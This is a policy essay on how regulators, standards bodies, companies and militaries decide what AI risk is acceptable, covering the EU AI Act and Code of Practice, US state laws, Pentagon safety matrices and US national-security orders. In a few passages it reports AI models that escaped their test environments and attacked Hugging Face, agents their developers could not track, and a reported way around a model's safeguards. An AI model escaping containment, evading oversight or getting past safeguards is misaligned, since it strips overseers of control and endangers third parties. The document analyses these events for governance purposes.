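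Article 9 does not define "acceptable" or specify who decides what is. Providers have the duty to comply, so they make that judgement, and for most high-risk uses they also check their own compliance. A national authority can disagree later, but the article sets no level of risk for it to enforce.

The rules on testing in Article 9 come closest to requiring a number. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A company whose software protects a power grid might decide in advance that it may miss no more than one dangerous overload in 10,000. Article 9 does not require the company to derive this performance criterion from a tolerable number of blackouts. But because the company must set the figure before testing, it can't simply pick one that its software has already met.

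The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required providers to judge "any" residual risk acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this unworkable and supported amendments that would have let providers consider what was reasonable and weigh costs against benefits, with more guidance from regulators. The final text is narrower. It refers to "relevant" residual risk and covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

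However, the Act still requires providers to reduce those risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and it does not mention cost. That wording seems stricter than Britain's "reasonably practicable". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets acceptable residual risk through proportionality and the ALARP principle. This reading is more workable because a literal one could oblige a company to spend millions on removing a trivial risk. Courts will not settle the question soon because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027–2028, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization.

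### The EU's code for the most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the provider of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. The code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

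The part on risk acceptance, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, works as follows.

1. The provider identifies the risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
2. For each risk, it sets "tiers" that it can measure and that it defines at least partly by what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached the highest tier.
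3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method keeps both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.
4. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates the probability and severity. The estimate may be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate".
5. It compares the result with its criteria and keeps a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around.
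6. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
7. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

To follow the code, the developer of the vulnerability-finding model could define a tier as the ability to break into a typical hospital network without expert help, and accept the risk from any model below that tier. As a safety margin, it might treat a model as having reached the tier once the model can complete half the steps of such an attack. The AI Office would see this reasoning, but the code doesn't specify whether one hospital shutdown in 20 years is acceptable, so two developers could both follow it while tolerating risks that differ a hundredfold.

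The duty to justify the criteria is the strongest part of this process, because it gives the AI Office an argument to challenge. Companies' 2025 policies still fell short when the Future of Life Institute compared them with the code. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its thresholds, and Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. xAI had not tied its numerical pass marks to any particular threat. All three companies could describe their criteria, but showing that those criteria keep the risk acceptable is much harder.

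The requirement for a tier that has not been reached also matters more as models improve. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack, so OpenAI would seem to need a higher tier. Without one, the company could not use its own scheme to show that a more capable model was more dangerous.

One weakness of the code is that a provider may confirm its framework, including the acceptance criteria, as late as two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then the provider will probably have most of the test results. A provider that already has a framework has less freedom because it must record how and why it made each change. But the code does not prohibit it from relaxing a criterion for a model that is nearly ready.

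The code also allows for marginal risk in two exemptions. Providers can skip some requirements, such as external evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. This limits the buildup of small increases in risk, since a provider can't keep comparing each model with its slightly riskier predecessor if that predecessor never had a full assessment. But the code also treats older models as safe unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

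The other exemption removes the commitment to protect a model against theft if anybody can already download a more capable one. This makes sense if the downloadable model is better at every dangerous task. But the code refers to "capabilities" in general, so the exemption could cover a model that is weaker overall but better at designing a pathogen.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

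So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

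On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including those that attacked Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

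These incidents also exposed a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after containment had failed. The code's signatories do promise to assess risks throughout development, but that promise is voluntary.

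The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

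The Commission can remove a model from the market. If it did so because a risk was too high, it would have to explain why the provider's judgement was wrong. That decision could do more to define "acceptable" than the Act or the code, but the provider would learn the limit only after exceeding it.

### Military and national-security uses

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers a private contractor building a targeting system as well as an army. It exists mainly for a constitutional reason, which is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

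Because the exemption depends on the word "exclusively", a company that sells the vulnerability-finding model to both hospitals and an intelligence agency must still manage its risks under the Act. The agency's own use is exempt. A separate version built only for the agency would also fall outside the Act, even if it were more dangerous. An exempt system comes back under the Act if somebody later uses it for another purpose, such as ordinary policing.

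The exemption therefore leaves some of the most consequential uses of AI without an EU standard, so each government has to decide for itself what risk to accept.

### US state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely it must be. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's newer framework uses similar figures.

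These figures determine which harms a developer must plan for, but they don't limit the chance of such harms. A large developer that puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 has the same basic duties as one that puts it at 1 in a million. Both must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, reduce the risk and decide on release. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

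Making a company's promises enforceable gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promises to stop 95% of attackers breaks its promise if it stops 94%, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. Jackson and colleagues find that SB 53, like the EU's rules and the Seoul commitments, largely leaves the methods of risk assessment undefined, so the law does little to prevent vague promises.

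The definition also leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. In the ransomware example, each successful attack cost its victim $1 million. If a model led to 2,000 more attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. SB 53 also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which works as a marginal-risk test against a world without AI. Finally, it excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which includes much military use.

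New York came closer to limiting the risk itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act largely into line with California's law. The final New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, in 2024.

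A ban on unreasonable risk would not have set a numerical limit in either state, but it would have let a court overrule a company's judgement. Without such a ban, a developer in either state can disclose a high risk, follow its own framework and release the model. Courts already decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and British judges built ALARP on a similar idea. Developers could fairly object that nobody knows what counts as reasonable for a technology with so few precedents, and that they would find out only when sued. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by publishing examples of good practice, as HSE does.

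Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which is useful when regulators have few staff. But if the company's framework commits it only to keeping risk "acceptable", the auditor has no standard for assessing whether executives judged well.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to define severity without setting a tolerable probability. Investigators can count deaths and losses after an incident, but nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe before a model's release. A legislator who proposed a tolerable chance of killing 50 people would also have to defend that figure to voters. A law could still require each developer to publish the chance it is prepared to accept, as Collman and colleagues want.

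### Voluntary standards

The most widely cited American guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST advises each organisation to determine and document its own risk tolerance rather than prescribing one, on the grounds that the right level depends on the context and any applicable laws or norms.

NIST says developers should safely stop development and deployment if, for example, severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risks. Taken literally, "present" covers both a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 10 billion chance, so the advice could stop almost any frontier project. Developers therefore have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before they can follow the advice.

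*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework for developers of large models. It makes setting risk-tolerance thresholds a minimum step, which developers should check whenever they decide whether to begin a major stage of development or deployment. It also recommends tracking important risks that developers cannot yet measure. The profile makes it harder for a company to overlook risk tolerance, but the company still sets its own thresholds.

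ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO's general guidance on risk to AI and likewise leaves the criteria to the organisation. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify that a company meets them. A certificate shows that the company has a process for setting and applying criteria, but not that the criteria are strict. Ziosi and colleagues point out that both standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

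European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard on AI risk management to support Article 9. The international standards are a poor fit because they focus on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules partly because companies needed the standards to be ready.

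A company that follows a European standard the Commission has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to comply with the law. The people who write the standard could therefore decide much of what "acceptable" means in practice, but standards writers usually avoid doing so. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. A similar AI standard would improve companies' procedures but leave them with the hardest choice, which is how much risk to accept.

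### International commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and the companies set no penalty for breaking these promises. In a separate statement at the summit, 27 countries and the EU supported work on thresholds for frontier AI.

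Many signatories published safety frameworks. They generally defined "intolerable risk" by what a model can do, without saying how likely a harm would have to be. Some companies did less. In November 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

The promise not to proceed has also weakened. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to stop promising a unilateral pause is hard to reconcile with the commitment it signed in Seoul, which made no exception for cases where a competitor is close behind. The Seoul commitments prompted companies to write down criteria that outsiders could compare, but did much less to make those criteria binding once competition increased.

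China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, is also guidance, not law. It covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, the setting it is used in and how widely it is used. Those factors can help officials decide which systems need more scrutiny, but they don't define a tolerable likelihood of harm. An experimental system with a handful of users, for instance, might be more likely to cause a disaster than a widely used one.

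Supporters of AI "red lines" would avoid much of this by banning certain uses and behaviours outright. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including scientists and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. Examples of what could be banned included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control.

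These examples would need different kinds of enforcement. If a government let inspectors in, they could examine its chain of command to check whether an AI system is in charge of launching missiles. Enforcing a ban on self-copying would depend on test results, so the ban would still need a performance criterion.

Governments were still far from a global agreement as the deadline approached. In late November 2026, Uuk relayed a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for an AI pact after failing to win over President Trump. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opportunity in the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress but expected an agreement to take time.

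## How do armed forces and intelligence agencies accept risk from their own AI?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly accept the risks of their own AI under internal rules, since laws such as the EU AI Act exempt military and national-security uses. The United States has published more of these rules than most countries. They usually specify which official may accept a risk, but seldom how much risk is acceptable.

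### The Pentagon's system-safety standard

Engineers who build equipment for the US armed forces follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). The Pentagon last amended it in September 2023, in the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) links that amendment to a plan for reducing harm to civilians and describes the path to a successor, MIL-STD-882F. The successor does not seem to have been issued yet, since a May 2026 supplement, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to 882E.

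Engineers assess each hazard separately, starting with how bad an accident could be. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is "critical" if it could partly disable someone for life, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Hazards that could cause only lesser injuries or losses are "marginal" or "negligible".

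The engineers then estimate how likely the accident is and read the risk level from a matrix. The figures in the left-hand column are examples from an appendix to the standard, and a programme may use others.

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
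| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the top acquisition official of the armed service or of the whole department. (The Pentagon began replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives" in November 2025.) The official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the command whose people and equipment will be exposed must also formally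 agree.

The matrix forbids no risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so an official can make a high risk acceptable by accepting it. By contrast, HSE's scheme includes a range of risks that a regulator must normally refuse, and the Walske criteria limit the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion regardless of who is in charge. Sending risks up the hierarchy still has some effect, because a manager who wants to field a dangerous system has to persuade a superior with less at stake in that programme and leave a record of the decision.

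The matrix is also coarse. Accidents that kill one soldier and accidents that kill 1,000 people are both catastrophic, and the "remote" level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. Assessing hazards one at a time can hide part of the risk. If a fatal accident has a chance of 2.4 in 1,000, the risk is rated high. But an engineer who divides it into three hazards, each with a chance of 0.8 in 1,000, gets three risks rated serious, none of which would have to go to the top acquisition official.

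### A targeting aid as adviser and as controller

The Pentagon treats software separately because engineers can seldom estimate how often a software function will fail. How thoroughly they must examine the software depends on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has.

A hypothetical AI system analyzes drone video and labels vehicles as military or civilian. If it labels a civilian vehicle as military, a strike could kill the people inside, so the hazard is catastrophic.

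When the system acts as an adviser, it shows its label to an operator, who checks it against radar and other intelligence before anyone fires. This use falls in the third of the standard's five categories, which covers software that informs a critical decision but whose errors can be caught by independent checks. If the system is instead an autonomous controller, it fires without anyone being able to step in, so it falls in the category for software with the most control.

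Suppose a system examines 500 civilian vehicles over its life and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mislabeling each one as military. If it fires at every vehicle it labels as military, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is about 1 in 20. If operators catch 99% of the wrong labels, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

| | Adviser | Autonomous controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal mistake | About 1 in 2,000 (remote) | About 1 in 20 (probable) |
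| Risk level | Serious | High |
| Analysis required | Requirements, architecture and design | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Testing required | In-depth safety testing | In-depth safety testing |
| Level recorded if this work is incomplete | Serious | High |
| Who can accept the risk | Program executive officer level | Top acquisition official of the service or department |

The adviser's risk is lower only if operators catch its wrong labels. If they are rushed and catch only 90% of them, the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 in 200. That makes the adviser a high risk, which only the top acquisition official can accept. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its operators had little time to check, and the battery shot down the jet, killing both crew members. The Pentagon's standard advises against relying only on training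 and procedures when a hazard could kill. A programme that relies on alert operators should measure how many errors they catch under realistic pressure and build in other safeguards.

If a person or a separate mechanism could stop the controller in time, it would move down one category but still need the same scrutiny, because both categories require the full analysis, including the code, when a mistake could be fatal. The Pentagon's plans are moving toward this kind of human oversight of AI. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans currently initiate them.

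The extra work required for the autonomous version is poorly suited to AI. Engineers can find errors in ordinary software by analysing its code, but what a trained model has learned about vehicles is in its weights, which they cannot read in the same way. They could complete all the required analysis and still not know why the model mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office accepts that system safety engineering needs further development for autonomy and AI.

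*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes a risk matrix that replaces probability with the effectiveness of safeguards. Engineers list the unsafe actions a system could take, such as marking a vehicle as hostile after a civilian car has taken its place, and trace how each could lead to harm. This would help a programme without failure data. But a safeguard that works well can still leave a large risk if the dangerous situation arises every day.

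A low risk from one system can also become substantial across a fleet. If the armed forces buy 200 of the advisers, the chance that at least one causes a fatal mistake is about 1 in 10. If all 200 run the same model, a type of vehicle that confuses one will probably confuse them all, and several mistakes could happen in the same week.

### Permission to operate

US agencies decide whether to accept a system's safety risk separately from the risk that somebody will hack it. They handle the hacking risk through an "authorisation to operate", which a system generally needs before it goes into use. This process applies to both intelligence agencies and armed forces, and includes AI that has nothing to do with weapons.

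The agency rates how much damage would follow if the system's information leaked, was altered or became unavailable. It selects security controls to match, and an assessor tests them and reports the gaps. An authorising official then reads the results and a plan for closing the gaps, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. Under the Pentagon's long-standing process, a system with high-risk gaps could operate only with permission from the chief information officer of its service or agency. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

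Suppose an intelligence agency wants to run the vulnerability-finding model on its own networks. The authorising official would ask who can see the list of unrepaired flaws and whether the model can reach systems outside its assignment. The official might approve the model for a month on an isolated network, on condition that staff repair the most serious flaws before connecting that network to anything else.

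The two kinds of acceptance can both miss the same risk. An authorising official may confirm that outsiders can't break into the targeting aid, but not ask how often it mislabels vehicles. The safety engineers may measure its errors on genuine video, but not consider that an enemy might paint vehicles to confuse it or tamper with its training data. Each group could reasonably believe that the other had covered deliberate deception. Somebody therefore has to assess how a security failure would affect safety.

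The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), known as NSPM-12, requires systems used for military and intelligence missions to at least match NIST's security standards from 12 June 2026, unless a government committee decides otherwise. Agency heads are accountable for their systems, but the committee or the director of the National Security Agency can order them to act against a threat, even if their own officials had accepted the risk. Under the safety standard, no outsider has a comparable power to overrule a decision to accept risk.

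### From restricted uses to required qualities

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), with a framework that restricted AI by use. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. That rule covered identifying civilians, so it would probably have applied to the targeting aid.

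Other uses were "high-impact", such as labelling somebody a suspected terrorist. For these, agencies had to follow minimum practices, including weighing the benefits against the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions, training its operators and monitoring it in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report every waiver, which made exceptions visible to others in government. The framework had no numerical limit either, but it gave officials a list of uses to refuse.

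President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 in NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The new memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it has four qualities:

- **Reliable:** it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robust:** it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions.
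- **Steerable:** people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives.
- **Controllable:** people can monitor what it does and take corrective action.

These definitions are useful headings for performance criteria, but each needs a numerical limit. For the targeting aid, reliability might mean mislabelling no more than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles in clear weather, and robustness might mean mislabelling no more than 1 in 1,000 in a dust storm. Steerability might mean that, after a new instruction to exclude ambulances, it fails to exclude them in no more than 1 in 10,000 cases. Controllability might mean that the crew can stop it within two seconds. NSPM-11 contains no such limits, so two agencies could describe very different systems as reliable.

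The four qualities also concern how well a system works, whereas NSM-25 focused on what agencies used it for. A reliable and controllable system can still serve a harmful purpose. NSPM-11 prohibits using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it requires agencies to respect civil liberties. But it does not repeat the earlier prohibition on removing humans from nuclear decisions, although Congress had endorsed human control over those decisions in the defence act for 2025.

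Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier that switched off a targeting aid in battle could get soldiers killed. But a developer that discovered a dangerous fault could not withdraw the model on its own, as it could from an ordinary customer. The agency would need its own staff to detect such faults and respond quickly.

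### The missing documents

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. By 3 September 2026, the Pentagon was to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and other officials were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. A strategy for managing AI risk and a set of standard testing methods were due by 3 October. None of the four appears to be public as of early December.

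Officials may still have met the deadlines. NSPM-11 requires publication of the testing methods only "where appropriate", and the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine without announcing it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the new documents contain any limit on risk. The doctrine states that relying exclusively on AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

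The last public version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development begins and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

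The targeting aid would need that review if it were an autonomous controller, but not if it were an adviser, because a human would then still select the targets. A programme could therefore avoid the review by having an operator approve every label without looking. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. A useful update would consider how much time and information the operator has, since these determine whether human approval is a real check.

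### Britain's approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Throughout a project's life, teams assess its ethical risks, including unintended harm and bias, and refer the most serious cases to senior officials or ministers. As in the United States, more senior people decide on higher risks, and JSP 936 sets no tolerable failure rate.

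JSP 936 works alongside Britain's existing military safety rules, which are stricter in that they make named officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for keeping risks to life both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This system followed an inquiry into a Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was deeply flawed, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was already safe.

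The American and British tests could lead to different decisions. Suppose a second sensor would halve the targeting aid's errors but delay the programme by three months. The American standard calls for reducing risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so a manager could cite the schedule as a reason to leave the sensor out. A British duty holder would have to show that the cost and delay were grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is harder, although an urgent military need could still justify leaving the sensor out. The British test, ALARP, developed to protect workers and people living near dangerous sites, so it gives less guidance on how to value the life of a civilian near an enemy position.

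### Should commanders decide?

Commanders have a strong claim to accept risk because waiting can also kill people. Suppose that 50 drones attack a base, and one person dies on average for every two that get through. Crews firing by hand would stop 40 drones, and an automatic system would stop 48. Switching to automatic fire would therefore save four lives on average. A distant official who wanted another month of tests might never see the deaths the delay caused.

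A commander also knows things that an engineer cannot predict when designing a system, such as whether civilians have left the area or whether the enemy has started using disguised vehicles. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use AI, and military law already makes commanders answerable for unlawful attacks. Taking away their discretion could leave them responsible for outcomes they had little power to change. The targeting doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

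However, the people who gain from a system may not be the people it endangers. Imagine that the automatic defence of the base has a 1 in 100 chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people on board. The expected loss is 1.5 passengers, less than the four lives saved, so a commander trying to minimise total deaths would switch it on. But the passengers gain nothing from the defence of the base. Under the Pentagon's process, a representative of the command responsible for the people exposed must agree to a serious or high risk, but nobody represents the passengers. Under HSE's principle that the final judgement belongs with those who bear the risk, somebody would have to speak for them, or at least the commander would have to follow a rule to close the airspace first if possible.

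Civilians near a target are in the same position. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Whatever caused the strike, a safety matrix that puts one death and 120 deaths in the same category gives officials no reason to treat the larger loss as worse.

Pressure to deploy can distort decisions about risk long before a battle. The officials who accept safety risks under the Pentagon's rules belong to the organisation that develops and buys the equipment, and their superiors are demanding speed. In July 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal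 memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such changes could make it clearer who is responsible for autonomous weapons. But officials whose success depends on fielding these weapons quickly are badly placed to judge whether more testing is worth the delay.

The case for leaving the decision to commanders is strongest when the danger is urgent and falls mainly on their own forces. It is much weaker for a flaw in software that hundreds of units use, because each commander sees only a small share of the risk and may not learn of mistakes elsewhere. Setting a limit on the overall error rate across all units before deployment would address that problem while still letting commanders decide when to use the system. In an emergency, a written waiver that expired after a few days would let a commander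 exceed the limit and give investigators a record of who accepted the risk and why.

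## Who should set the limits when national security is at stake?

The government controls the targeting aids whose risks military officers accept, but private companies control the most capable AI models and can sell the public a tool that a hostile state could use against hospitals or power grids. No U.S. federal law specifies how much of this risk is tolerable or who should decide. Since June 2026, an executive order has given the leading role in examining such models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, but the companies still decide whether to release them.

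### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of AI models' advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
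3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

Developers can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

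The threshold determines which models the government reviews, not how much risk is tolerable. Suppose the developer of the vulnerability-finding model submits it, and testers find that it can shut down a typical hospital's network unaided. The order doesn't specify whether that is too dangerous, which safeguards would be enough or who may accept the remaining risk, and the developer could release the model on day 31. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify for review.

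The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

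### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Trump's Commerce Department turned to a different law on 12 June, ten days after he signed the order. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that day that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days later. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts 19 days, which would include both the first day and the last.

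The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. It was unclear whether anyone else had checked the finding. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, even within the United States. But when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server, the software itself never goes abroad. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

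Some observers might suspect retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Rasser's criticism does not depend on that theory, because he argues that even a sound technical case should go through a structured process instead of a private dispute between companies and officials.

An emergency can justify acting before anyone has written a criterion. If the flaw was serious, 18 days without the models may have been a small loss. But the government should have specified what evidence would end the suspension, so that Anthropic knew what to fix. Restricting users by nationality also fitted the problem poorly, because a way around the safeguards would work just as well for an American criminal.

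### The undisclosed framework

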